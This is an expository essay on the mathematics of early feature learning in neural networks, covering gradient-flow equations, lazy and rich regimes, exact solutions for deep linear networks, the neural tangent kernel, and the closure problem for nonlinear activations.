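# Why feature learning early in neural network training is hard to analyse

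## The network, its training equations and the early phase

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Hidden neurons, which sit between the input and the output, each compute a simple function of the input. These functions are random before training, but after successful training many of the neurons respond to something useful, such as an edge in an image or a combination of measurements that predicts the label. Researchers call this change feature learning and credit it with much of the success of deep learning. How it begins is still hard to work out mathematically, even for small networks.

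*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of analysing training to complexity rather than missing information. A researcher can write down the training rule exactly and record every weight and gradient, but the equations are nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional. The equations for a network with a single hidden layer already have all three properties, and much of the theory concerns that case.

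### The equation of motion of one neuron

The two-layer network is

f(x) = Σ a_i σ(w_i·x),

where x is an input vector with d entries, w_i is the vector of input weights of hidden neuron i, and a_i is that neuron's output weight. The activation function σ is a fixed nonlinear function of one number. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training should bring f(x) close to a target y, and the squared loss measures the gap:

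L = ½ E[(y − f(x))²],

with E the average over the data.

Gradient descent moves each weight downhill on the loss by the slope times a small number called the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent does the same but estimates the slope from one or a few examples. As the learning rate shrinks to zero, the steps of gradient descent approach a smooth path called gradient flow, which obeys dw_i/dt = −∂L/∂w_i. Theorists like gradient flow because they can treat training as a differential equation. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) derives equations for stochastic gradient descent in which the terms proportional to the learning rate reproduce gradient flow, and a further term, proportional to the square of the learning rate, carries the sampling noise that gradient flow omits.

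The chain rule gives the derivative. The square contributes the factor −(y − f(x)), and a small change in w_i changes f(x) at the rate a_i σ'(w_i·x) x, where σ' is the slope of the activation. So

dw_i/dt = a_i E[(y − f(x)) σ'(w_i·x) x],

and, by the same steps, da_i/dt = E[(y − f(x)) σ(w_i·x)].

One of the two sources of difficulty in the equation for w_i is the residual, y − f(x). Since f includes every neuron, the motion of each depends on all the others. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) note in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that neurons in a two-layer network trained on squared loss interact only through the residual. If the residual were a known function of time, each neuron would evolve independently.

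The other is σ'(w_i·x), which makes the equation nonlinear even for a single neuron. With ReLU the slope is 1 on examples where the neuron is active and 0 elsewhere, so the average runs only over the active examples, and this set changes as w_i changes direction. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) uses this structure, in which the average that drives a neuron depends on the other weights only through the network's output, and on the neuron's own weights only through the sign of w_i·x for each training example. While the signs stay fixed, the problem is fairly tractable. But the number of possible sign patterns for n examples in d dimensions can grow like n^d, and a neuron may pass through many of them.

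Without the nonlinearity, σ' equals 1 everywhere and the equation simplifies to dw_i/dt = a_i (E[y x] − E[f(x) x]). Training then depends on the data only through the correlation of input with target and the covariance of the inputs, both fixed before training starts. Exact solutions rely on this, but with a nonlinear σ the relevant averages change with the weights.

For ReLU, the difference a_i² − |w_i|² keeps its starting value throughout training. This is because multiplying the equation for w_i by w_i and the equation for a_i by a_i gives equal right-hand sides whenever zσ'(z) = σ(z), which ReLU satisfies. For smooth activations such as tanh, the difference drifts. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) show in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that zσ'(z) − σ(z), which is tiny near z = 0, controls this drift. The relation is helpful but far from a solution, since it still leaves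 d free parameters in each neuron.

### What an analyst can hope for

The ideal result is a closed-form solution, a formula that gives every weight at time t from the starting weights and the data. For networks that are nonlinear in both weights and inputs, such formulas exist only in special cases. Simon and colleagues report that no unified framework connects them.

A more modest aim is to find a small closed set of equations, in which the rates of change of a few summary quantities depend only on those quantities. A computer can then integrate the equations without tracking individual weights. Mori and Weber obtain such a set for a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at several positions of the input. They train this "student" network to imitate a fixed "teacher" network on Gaussian inputs. As the number D of input features per position goes to infinity, the inner products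 among the student's weight vectors, and between those and the teacher's, follow a deterministic set of equations. In one of their simulations, with D = 1,000, twelve distinct numbers replace the student's 3,000 weights, and the predicted error curve matches the simulated one. This result depends on the Gaussian inputs, which make the inner products sufficient.

When even this fails, an analyst may still prove upper and lower bounds on the time at which a quantity crosses a threshold. Rawal and DeWeese prove a result of this kind for networks of any depth with smooth activations. They show how the length of the first plateau, the initial stretch in which the loss hardly falls, scales with the size of the starting weights, but they do not determine the multiplying constant. In their experiments, they fitted that constant at one starting size and used it to predict the plateau's length at the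 others. The predictions closely matched the measured lengths.

### Features, and the lazy and rich regimes

A feature is a function of the input that a hidden neuron, or a group of them, computes. In the two-layer network the simplest example is σ(w_i·x). Feature learning means that these functions change during training in a way that helps the task, but this last condition is hard to make precise. According to Simon and colleagues, researchers agree only that the hidden activations on a given example must at least move away from their starting values. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) takes a stricter definition from work on very wide networks, which requires the covariance of a layer's features to change by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows. Any network of finite width satisfies this trivially, so the paper also counts changes in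 which neurons are active on which inputs. Neither change has to be useful to qualify. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) proposes a definition that ties learned features to lower estimation error, and presents it as a first attempt.

A network can also fit its data with almost no change in its features. If it has very many neurons, each can change negligibly while their combined effect changes the output a great deal. The network then stays close to its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights around their initial values, and training becomes a linear problem. This is called the lazy regime, as opposed to the rich regime, in which the hidden features change substantially.

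The scale of the network's output largely determines whether training is lazy or rich. In the limit of infinite width, multiplying the last layer by 1/√width gives lazy training, while multiplying it by 1/width gives rich training. Simon and colleagues reproduce a demonstration at finite size, in which a network of 200 ReLU neurons learns from a teacher network of three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the neurons' weights grow and cluster around the teacher's directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely move, although the loss still falls.

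Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, treats the regimes as the ends of a continuous scale of "richness". *Get rich quick* (2024) adds that the relative size of the two layers' weights matters as well as their overall size, and that in nonlinear networks an imbalance can push training toward either regime. It also notes that researchers often define the rich regime merely as "not lazy". *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) similarly objects that networks with quite different learned features all count as rich. Classifying a network as rich therefore shows that its features changed during training, but gives little information about what it learned.

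### The early phase

The early phase runs from the first step until the hidden weights have a clear, non-random relation to the target. The loss is a poor measure of progress through this phase. Boursier and Flammarion study ReLU networks whose weights start at a small scale λ. For a time proportional to ln(1/λ), all the weights stay small and the output stays near zero, so the loss hardly changes. Meanwhile, most neurons that remain active turn towards a few directions that the data determine. Much of what the network will later represent may therefore be settled before the loss falls noticeably.

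Small initialization also temporarily removes one of the two difficulties, the coupling between neurons. While f(x) is close to zero, the residual is close to y, so the neurons evolve almost independently. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes replacing the output with zero as the key idea of the analysis. The factor σ' remains, and the approximation fails once the outputs grow. According to the same survey, extending the analysis to ReLU networks with more than two layers is widely open. The later theorem of Rawal and DeWeese covers deep networks but requires an activation that is smooth at zero, which excludes ReLU.

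### Four meanings of symmetry at the start

Descriptions of early training often call the starting weights symmetric. The word covers four different situations.

If two neurons start with exactly equal input and output weights, their training equations are identical, so they stay equal throughout training. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves this for a broad class of networks, whose units may also be convolutional kernels or attention heads. If all the neurons in a layer start at zero, the layer behaves like a single neuron, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains. Sampling noise does not make equal neurons differ, because every neuron receives the same examples. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, does make them differ, according to *Dive into Deep Learning*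 (2021). Equal neurons also create saddles, which are points where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

In a sign-paired initialisation, each neuron has a twin with the same input weights and the opposite output weight, so their contributions cancel and the initial output is exactly zero. Analysts use this mainly to make the initial residual equal to the target. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed the construction in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, after proving that, in the lazy regime, a random non-zero initial output adds to the error on new data. Their version leaves the linearised dynamics at the start unchanged. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) notes that the construction also makes the starting weights perfectly correlated in pairs. Unlike equal neurons, the twins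 separate at once, because their values of a_i have opposite signs and the equation of motion therefore sends their input weights in opposite directions.

Each neuron's initial weights are usually drawn independently from the same distribution. The neurons then differ in any single run, but swapping their labels leaves the joint probability distribution of their weights unchanged. *Exchangeability in Neural Network Architectures and its Application to Dynamic Pruning* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training preserves this symmetry. Relabelling the neurons and then taking a gradient step gives the same weights as taking the step and then relabelling, so a neuron's label has no effect on how its weights are updated. Because the symmetry applies to the distribution over possible runs, neurons can still take on quite different roles in each run, but no theory can predict from the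 architecture and the data alone which neuron will take which role.

The last kind of symmetry concerns the input space. Gaussian starting weights have the same distribution after any rotation. When a fully connected network is trained from them, rotating the data therefore rotates the learned function in the same way, in distribution. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) uses this property to show limits on what such training can learn. An algorithm with this property that learns one target must learn every rotated copy of it equally well. If the copies are so varied that no single function correlates with most of them, gradient descent with a little added noise cannot learn the target efficiently. For inputs on a sphere, the paper shows that such training can efficiently do better than always outputting zero only when the target has a non-negligible component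 of low polynomial degree. This condition still applies to networks with more than two layers.

A neuron's overlap is the inner product of its normalised weight vector with a direction that matters for the target. The same symmetry makes this overlap small at the start of training. For a random vector in d dimensions, it is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d = 10,000.

### The growth equation

A small overlap is a serious problem only if it grows slowly, and one equation describes the growth in many settings:

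dx/dt = c·x^(p−1).

Here x is no longer the network's input but a small positive number, such as an overlap or the size of a weight, and c is a positive constant. Separating the variables solves it. To go from x₀ to a threshold b takes (b − x₀)/c when p = 1, ln(b/x₀)/c when p = 2, and (x₀^(2−p) − b^(2−p))/((p − 2)c) when p is 3 or more. With c = 1 and a threshold of 0.1:

| p | x at time t | Time from 0.01 | Time from 0.001 |
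|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₀ + t | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | x₀·e^t | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/(1/x₀ − t) | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 1/√(1/x₀² − 2t) | 4,950 | 499,950 |

Making the starting value ten times smaller hardly changes the time x takes to reach 0.1 for p = 1, doubles it for p = 2, and multiplies it by about 11 for p = 3 and 101 for p = 4. For p = 4, x spends most of this time near its starting value, taking 3,750 of the 4,950 units to move from 0.01 to 0.02. The formula then gives infinity only 50 units after x reaches 0.1. In a network, growth stops before that because the residual shrinks. For large p, the equation therefore predicts a long flat stretch followed by a sudden change, with no external trigger.

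The exponent p can depend on the network's depth, its activation and the target. If a signal passes through r small weights of equal size x, the output contains their product, and the gradient for any one weight contains the product of the other r − 1, so p = r. Rawal and DeWeese start from this linear example and prove that the same three scalings hold in deep networks with smooth activations, where r is the number of layers that start small. In Kunin and colleagues' analysis, the size of a nearly silent neuron follows the growth equation, with p = 2 if the activation σ is roughly linear near zero and p = 3 if σ squares its argument. If the target depends on a single direction, the target's shape sets p for the overlap with that direction.

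Mori and Weber give an example consistent with p = 2. When their student's kernel is larger than the teacher's, training must escape a symmetric saddle, starting from random fluctuations of order 1/√D. This takes on the order of D log D examples, compared with order D when the kernels match. Setting x₀ = 1/√D in the growth equation gives a waiting time that increases as ½ ln D, which explains the log D factor.

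The constant c is usually the hard part, because in a network it stands for an average over the data that contains both the residual and σ', and both change during training. A proof that uses the growth equation has to show that c varies little until x reaches the threshold.

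## The cases that can be solved exactly

Researchers have found closed-form solutions for two families of networks. Simon and colleagues describe one as linearised in the data and the other as linearised in the parameters.

Removing a network's activation functions linearises it in the data. This gives a deep linear network, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x, where each W is a weight matrix. However many layers it has, it can only represent what a single matrix could. Its training is still nonlinear because the output depends on a product of weights.

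Linearisation in the parameters keeps the activation functions but replaces the network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights θ₀:

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

This is linear in the weights θ, but the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) can be a complicated function of x. A linearised network can therefore have nonlinear features, but they stay fixed during training. The features of a deep linear network are always linear in x, although they can change as it trains.

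### Learning one mode at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the two-layer linear network f(x) = W₂W₁x, which may have several outputs. With time measured in units that absorb the learning rate, gradient flow gives

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁Σ), dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁Σ)W₁ᵀ.

Here Σ is the correlation matrix of the inputs and C is the correlation of outputs with inputs. The equations are cubic in the weights, and every weight still depends on the others.

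Saxe and colleagues first assume that the inputs are whitened, meaning rescaled so that Σ is the identity matrix. C then contains all the relevant information about the data. The singular value decomposition splits C into modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength s that measures how strongly the input direction predicts the output direction. In data about living things, for instance, a strong mode might separate plants from animals and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

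For mode α, let w_α be the vector of weights from its input direction to the hidden neurons, and a_α the vector from the hidden neurons to its output direction. Then

dw_α/dt = (s_α − a_α·w_α) a_α − Σ_{β≠α} (a_β·w_α) a_β,

and a_α obeys the same equation with the two letters exchanged. The first term makes the two vectors of a mode grow and point the same way. The sum is a competition between modes, which pushes them towards separate directions in the hidden layer.

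The next assumption is an aligned start. Both vectors of a mode begin parallel to a hidden direction that belongs to that mode alone, at right angles to those of the other modes. Every product in the sum is then zero and remains zero. Such starting points form an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once on it. Each mode now needs only two numbers, the sizes w and a of its vectors:

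dw/dt = a(s − aw), da/dt = w(s − aw).

As in ReLU networks, a² − w² keeps its starting value. The strength the network has learned for the mode is u = aw, and the product rule gives

du/dt = (a² + w²)(s − u).

The last assumption is balance, a = w at the start. The conservation law then keeps a and w equal, a² + w² becomes 2u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

From a starting strength u₀, the solution is u(t) = s·e^(2st)/(e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀), and u reaches half of s at time ln((s − u₀)/u₀)/(2s). While u is small, this is the growth equation with p = 2 and c = 2s. The data therefore determine c, which is hard to control in a nonlinear network.

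Suppose the data contain one mode with s = 2 and one with s = 1, both starting at a strength of 0.001. The first reaches half strength at t ≈ 1.90 and the second at t ≈ 3.45. The table shows their strengths and the loss, excluding error that no linear map could remove.

| Time | Mode with s = 2 | Mode with s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.007 | 2.39 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.052 | 0.77 |
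| 3 | 1.98 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

By t = 1 the stronger mode has grown 53-fold, but the loss has fallen by less than 5%. When the stronger mode reaches half strength, the weaker one is at about 4% of its final value.

A smaller starting value separates the modes further in time. With u₀ = 10⁻⁶, the half-strength times become 3.63 and 6.91, while the rise from 10% to 90% of full strength still takes 1.10 and 2.20. The loss curve of a network with small starting weights can therefore look like a staircase. On each flat step, the weights are near a saddle where some modes have reached full strength and the rest are close to zero. Two-layer linear networks have many such saddles, but all their local minima are global.

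With L aligned and equal layers, the weight x in each layer obeys dx/dt = x^(L−1)(s − x^L), so p = L. If each weight starts at 0.0316, which gives u₀ = 0.001 in two layers, adding a third layer increases the half-strength times from 1.90 and 3.45 to about 15 and 31, because the product of the starting weights is tiny. When Saxe and colleagues instead fixed that product at 0.001 and tuned the learning rate separately for each depth, the training time on handwritten digits levelled off as depth increased to 100 layers.

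They also compared their formula with two networks that violate its assumptions, one linear and one tanh. Both were trained from small random weights on 32 orthogonal input patterns with tree-structured outputs. The formula approximated the learning curves of both reasonably well. They caution that the agreement for tanh probably depends on the problem, and that their solutions should fail once a network enters its nonlinear range.

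### What the assumptions remove

Without an activation function, training depends on the data only through C and Σ, so a deep linear network cannot make progress on a target that has no linear correlation with the inputs.

Whitening removes the interaction between correlated input directions. Saxe and colleagues can relax this assumption only for inputs whose main axes of variation coincide with the input directions of the modes. Whitening also excludes a case where feature learning is useful. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) calculated how a single gradient step changes each layer's features, then fitted a regularised regression on the new features. When the inputs varied equally in all directions, the new features never beat the best regression on the original ones. They helped when one input direction had unusually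 high variance and was sufficiently related to the target. Whitened models are therefore better suited to showing how features form than why they improve predictions.

An aligned start removes the competition between modes, but it seems the most artificial of the assumptions because it requires knowing the answer before training. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) show in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* that small weights make it much less artificial. They set the output layer to zero and the input layer to √(2ρ) times a random matrix with orthonormal columns, and let all the dimensions grow in proportion. As ρ shrinks, training separates into two stages. In the first, whose length does not depend on ρ, the network's singular directions turn towards those of C while the loss stays at its initial value. In the second, the modes grow one after another, strongest first, and a mode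 of strength s appears at about ln(1/ρ)/(2s). This time is the leading term of Saxe and colleagues' formula when u₀ is about the size of ρ. Simulations with 500 input dimensions follow the predicted curves.

The aligned start is therefore a good description of a small random start after a short initial period. A formula that assumes alignment leaves out that period, which is part of the early phase and is when the hidden layer first turns towards the target. Martin and colleagues cover this period for linear networks, although they still need whitened inputs and a special relation between the layers.

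Balance removes the last free number in each mode. Random weights are not exactly balanced, and they never become so under gradient flow, because it conserves a² − w². *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) measures the imbalance in two- and four-layer linear networks that start unbalanced. The difference between neighbouring layers shrinks relative to the size of the weights, mostly because the weights grow, but it never becomes as small as in networks that start balanced.

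For small starts the error is modest. Writing δ for a² − w², the mode equation without the balance assumption is

du/dt = √(δ² + 4u²)(s − u),

which approaches the balanced equation once u is much larger than |δ|. In the example above, an imbalance of 0.01, ten times the starting strength, moves the half-strength time of the weaker mode from 3.45 to about 2.9.

### Exact solutions for unbalanced starts

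If the imbalance |δ| is much larger than the mode strengths, the square root is nearly constant and the equation becomes du/dt ≈ |δ|(s − u). The strength then rises without an initial plateau, at a rate that does not depend on s. With δ = 10, the modes with s = 2 and s = 1 both reach half strength at t ≈ 0.07.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, obtained this transition as part of a more general solution that does not need an aligned start. The solution requires whitened inputs, a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, and starting weights with W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI. Here λ corresponds to δ and is the same for every hidden direction. Under these conditions, the products W₁ᵀW₁, W₂W₁ and W₂W₂ᵀ obey a matrix Riccati equation, a type of quadratic differential equation with a known solution. If the start is also aligned, the learning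 curves change from S-shaped at λ = 0 to exponential as λ goes to plus or minus infinity. A common random initialisation approaches the condition on the weights as the network becomes very wide.

The solution also shows which layers learn the structure of the task. With λ = 0, both layers learn the task's modes. With a large |λ|, only the layer with the smaller weights adapts to the task, while the other stays close to a task-independent map. A network can therefore train almost lazily and still learn task-specific weights in one layer.

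*Get rich quick* solves the case of one linear hidden neuron, f(x) = a w·x, whose weight vector w starts in an arbitrary direction. If the starting weights are balanced and very small, w first turns towards the target direction, and then the output grows. If a is much larger than w, the direction turns quickly and the output then approaches the target exponentially. If w is much larger than a, a first adjusts to give the best fit available along the current direction of w. w turns only later, at a rate proportional to 1/|δ|, so feature learning is delayed.

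Not all of these conclusions carry over to nonlinear networks. In linear networks, according to the same paper, rapid feature learning requires balance. In a ReLU network, large output weights can speed it up, because they make the input weights turn quickly, which changes the set of examples on which each neuron is active. A linear neuron has no such set, so an exact solution for a linear network can give the wrong sign for the effect of a training choice in a nonlinear one.

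The solution in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (Xu and Ziyin, 2024) allows any starting weights and any width, but requires all the inputs to lie on one line. In this solution, the squared speed of learning is the sum of two terms. One depends on the correlation between input and target and is associated with feature learning. The other depends only on the inputs, the width and the starting weights, and when it dominates, training is lazy. The problem of small overlaps doesn't arise, because with inputs on a line there is no unknown direction to discover.

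*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) points out that the oldest exact solution, which Fukumizu published in 1998, requires balanced weights and so excludes ordinary Gaussian initialization. The paper gives explicit solutions for Gaussian initialization in a family of models that includes the linear network with one hidden layer.

### Why the kernel case is solvable

The linearised network has a simpler solution that holds for any activation function. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the output of any network at an input x changes according to

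df(x)/dt = E[K(x, x')(y' − f(x'))],

where the average runs over training examples x' with targets y', and K(x, x') = ∇f(x)·∇f(x'). The function K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on x' changes the output at x. For the two-layer network of the previous section,

K(x, x') = Σ σ(w_i·x)σ(w_i·x') + Σ a_i² σ'(w_i·x)σ'(w_i·x') x·x',

with the sums running over the hidden neurons.

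In general K changes during training, and the equation is as hard as the original one. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that K stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. Their theorem assumes Gaussian starting weights, a factor of 1/√width in each layer and a smooth activation function. With K constant, the equation is linear in f. If f* is the target, then

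f_t = f* + e^(−tΠ)(f₀ − f*),

where Π is the linear operator that averages a function against K. The eigenfunctions of Π are fixed patterns over the inputs, and the error along each shrinks as e^(−λt), with λ now standing for its eigenvalue. Every component of the error with a positive eigenvalue starts to shrink at once, as in the growth equation with p = 1. Some components may take very long to learn, but none of them has to wait for its own growth to speed up.

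K is constant in this lazy limit because the hidden features are constant. K depends on the features σ(w_i·x), their slopes and the output weights. If any of these changed appreciably, K would generally become another unknown multiplying the residual, and the equation would no longer be linear.

In a deep linear network, the kernel K can change during training. For a single aligned mode, K is a² + w², the factor that multiplies s − u in the mode equation. With balanced layers, K equals 2u, so it grows as the network learns the mode, which speeds up further learning. This feedback produces both the plateau and the sudden rise. With a large imbalance, K stays near |δ|, so there is no feedback and u approaches s exponentially.

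Simon and colleagues credit the kernel solution with accurately predicting the test error of linearised networks and with showing how architecture determines which functions a network fits easily. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning of language models takes place close to the linearised regime. However, they report that linearised networks often give too high an estimate of how many examples a real network needs. Useful features never arise in the kernel theory, so it serves as a baseline for studying how they first arise.

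### How long a linear description lasts

*The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that, early in training, the outputs of a nonlinear two-layer network can closely match those of a linear model trained directly on the inputs.

The theorem requires inputs with mean zero and no dominant direction. Each input must be a linear transformation of a vector with independent entries that rarely take extreme values. Gaussian inputs and many others qualify. The dimension d must be large, and the number of examples must exceed d^(1+α) for some small constant α. If only the first layer trains, a width above d^(1+α) is enough, which is far less than kernel theory usually requires. The activation can be ReLU, tanh or most other common choices, and the targets only have to be bounded. The weights start in sign-paired form, so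 the initial output is zero.

Under these conditions, the average squared difference between the two models stays below a negative power of d for about d·log d/η steps, where η is the learning rate. If the inputs also vary by similar amounts in all directions, this is long enough for the linear model to come close to its best fit. When the second layer also trains, the linear model needs one extra feature that depends on the length of the input vector.

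The proof relies on the fact that two random high-dimensional inputs are nearly perpendicular and have nearly the same length, so x·x'/d is close to zero for almost every pair. The kernel at the start of training depends on the inputs mainly through this number. Expanding the kernel around zero leaves a constant and a term proportional to x·x', which is the kernel of a linear model. Hu and colleagues also show that the kernel changes little over the period in question, so during this time the network is close to linear in both its inputs and its parameters.

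In one experiment, a network with 256 hidden neurons was trained on 50-dimensional Gaussian inputs, with targets from a smaller network. For the first 1,000 steps, the larger network's loss was indistinguishable from that of the linear model. After that, the network kept improving but the linear model did not. Networks with four hidden layers, both fully connected and convolutional, behaved similarly on small images of cats and horses.

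This is strong evidence that the network's output can be simple at first. It is weaker evidence about how feature learning starts, because the proof relies on showing that the quantities that determine the features have barely changed. The theorem stops applying at about the point where the nonlinear part of the target begins to matter, and it applies to starting weights of ordinary size. Boursier and Flammarion's result for very small starting weights shows that the features can change while the output is still simple.

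In *Physics of Feature Learning 1* (January 2026), Liu, Zheng and Qu trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons to fit the sum of sin²(10x_i) over ten Gaussian inputs, using 500 examples. They tracked the loss and the number of nonlinear neurons, meaning those active on some inputs and inactive on others. In the second hidden layer, this number dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and then stayed at about 14 until step 500, while the loss remained near 1. Between steps 500 and 1,500, the number rose and the loss fell slowly. After that, the number was constant and the loss fell exponentially.

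The loss on the plateau was close to that of a linear regression from the inputs to the target. This is consistent with a network learning the linear part of a problem before it develops nonlinear features, but the choice of target makes the evidence weak. Since sin² has the same value at x and −x, the target has no linear correlation with any input, and the best linear fit is essentially the target's average. The variance around that average is about 1.25, so a network that had learned only to output the average would have almost the same loss. Liu and colleagues also used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's step and so does not follow the gradient-flow equations. They present their account of the phases as hypotheses.

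*The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) gives a clearer example from particle physics. It studies a network fitted to data from collisions that probe the inside of the proton. When the weights start small, the loss stays on a single plateau while the network acts as a linear model. The loss drops when the hidden layers saturate, meaning their activation functions leave the nearly straight part of their range. The paper contrasts this with deep linear networks, where each plateau separates one linear map from another of higher rank. In the proton network, the linear description stops being valid when the loss leaves the plateau, so a theory of linear networks cannot describe the training that follows.

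### Models that are nonlinear in both senses

Simon and colleagues' list of solvable cases that are nonlinear in both weights and inputs includes Gaussian inputs with targets that depend on only a few directions, networks with quadratic activations, student networks that imitate a teacher, modular arithmetic tasks and simplified attention layers. Researchers have proved that in some of these models a nonlinear network learns from fewer examples than any kernel method, a result that neither linearisation could show.

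Each model captures one part of nonlinear training. Simon and colleagues attribute the lack of a common framework to the data. Once a model is nonlinear in both senses, the data distribution affects it in more complex ways, and a method that works for Gaussian inputs may have no equivalent for other distributions. The first of the ten open directions they list is to find a tractable model that is nonlinear in both senses.

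## How a nonlinear activation couples the weights

Linear networks have exact solutions because the data enter their training equations only through two fixed matrices. To see what a nonlinear activation changes, replace f(x) in the equation of motion by its sum over neurons:

dw_i/dt = a_i E[y σ'(w_i·x) x] − a_i Σ_j a_j E[σ(w_j·x) σ'(w_i·x) x].

The first average is the effect of the target on neuron i, and the second is the effect of neuron j on neuron i. In a linear network, the weights factor out of both averages, leaving only E[y x] and E[x xᵀ].

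Suppose that σ(z) = z³. The second average becomes 3E[(w_j·x)³(w_i·x)² x], which expands into averages of products of six input entries. With 100 input entries, there are about 1.6 billion distinct averages of this form, compared with 5,050 distinct entries in E[x xᵀ]. A polynomial activation of degree q gives products of up to 2q entries, and a non-polynomial activation such as tanh gives products of every order.

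### The closure problem

An analyst who tries to follow a few summary quantities instead of all the weights runs into the closure problem. The rates of change of those quantities usually depend on other quantities, whose rates of change depend on still others. This is a bigger obstacle than a huge table of fixed numbers, which would mainly make the computation harder.

*Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for a set of summary quantities to have closed equations. Any two weight settings that agree on those quantities must also agree on their rates of change. The paper's simplest example is a network with two weights, whose output is u = aw and whose target is 2. The settings (a, w) = (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give an output of 1, but gradient flow initially raises the output at a rate of 2 from the first and 4.25 from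 the second, so knowing the current output is not enough to predict later outputs.

Adding the kernel K = a² + w² solves the problem, because dK/dt = 4u(2 − u) involves only u. However, this replaces two weights with two summary quantities, so the analyst still has two variables to track. In larger nonlinear networks, the outputs and the kernel together are generally not enough to determine how they change.

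Closed equations are harder to find for networks with more layers. *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tried to describe very wide multilayer networks with nested distributions of weights, but found no finite number of them that gave closed equations. It instead obtained a limit by following the weights from their random starting values.

### Activation patterns that move

ReLU has no finite list of data moments either, but on a finite dataset it has a simpler structure. Call the set of training examples on which a neuron is active its activation pattern. All neurons with the same pattern respond to the same vector g, the average of residual times input over the whole dataset with the inactive examples counted as zero. Their equations are

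dw_i/dt = a_i g, da_i/dt = w_i·g.

For a given g, these are linear in the neuron's own weights, so an analyst can sum them over all neurons that share a pattern.

Wang and colleagues did this for a network with a single input number, in which each neuron also has a bias, a trainable constant added before the activation. Five averages per pattern are enough. They tested this on a network of 240 neurons and 720 parameters, with three training examples and three occupied patterns. The 15 equations reproduced the network's outputs on the training examples to within about 10⁻¹³, while the error of a fixed-kernel approximation grew during training.

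The reduction works only until some neuron's activation pattern changes. That neuron then joins a different group, and updating the group averages requires its individual weights, which the averages do not record. Predicting when the next neuron will switch also requires individual weights, which the reduction was meant to eliminate. The test covered a short stretch of training in which no neuron switched, but during feature learning the neurons' weight vectors change direction, so neurons tend to switch.

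The savings also shrink as the input grows. With d input entries and a bias, the same calculation needs (d + 1)(d + 4)/2 numbers per pattern, or 5,252 when d = 100. These numbers give the network's outputs only on the training examples. Wang and colleagues prove that any smooth summary that reproduces their network's entire function must contain at least two thirds as many numbers as the network has parameters. They offer no comparable reduction for smooth activations such as GELU, which is common in language models.

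### Gaussian inputs and the Hermite expansion

When the inputs are Gaussian, their mean and covariance determine all their other moments. If the input entries are independent standard Gaussians and neurons i and j have weight vectors of length 1, then z_i = w_i·x and z_j = w_j·x are standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ = w_i·w_j, the overlap between the two neurons. The average over inputs of any function of z_i and z_j therefore depends on the weights only through ρ.

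Hermite polynomials turn this dependence into a power series. The first four, scaled so that each has an average square of 1, are

h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

Polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated, even when one takes z_i as its argument and the other takes z_j. For two of the same degree k, E[h_k(z_i) h_k(z_j)] = ρ^k. Writing the activation as σ(z) = Σ c_k h_k(z) therefore gives

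E[σ(z_i) σ(z_j)] = Σ c_k² ρ^k.

In the squared loss, the neurons interact through this average, multiplied by their output weights. The degree-k part of the activation contributes in proportion to the k-th power of the overlap ρ. For d = 10,000, ρ is typically about 0.01 early in training, so the third-degree term contains a factor of one in a million. Dropping all terms above the second degree therefore looks harmless.

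How long it stays harmless depends on how ρ changes. The slope of the interaction, Σ k c_k² ρ^(k−1), sets how strongly the neurons affect each other. For ReLU this slope is exactly ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), while the terms of the first two degrees sum to ¼ + ρ/(2π).

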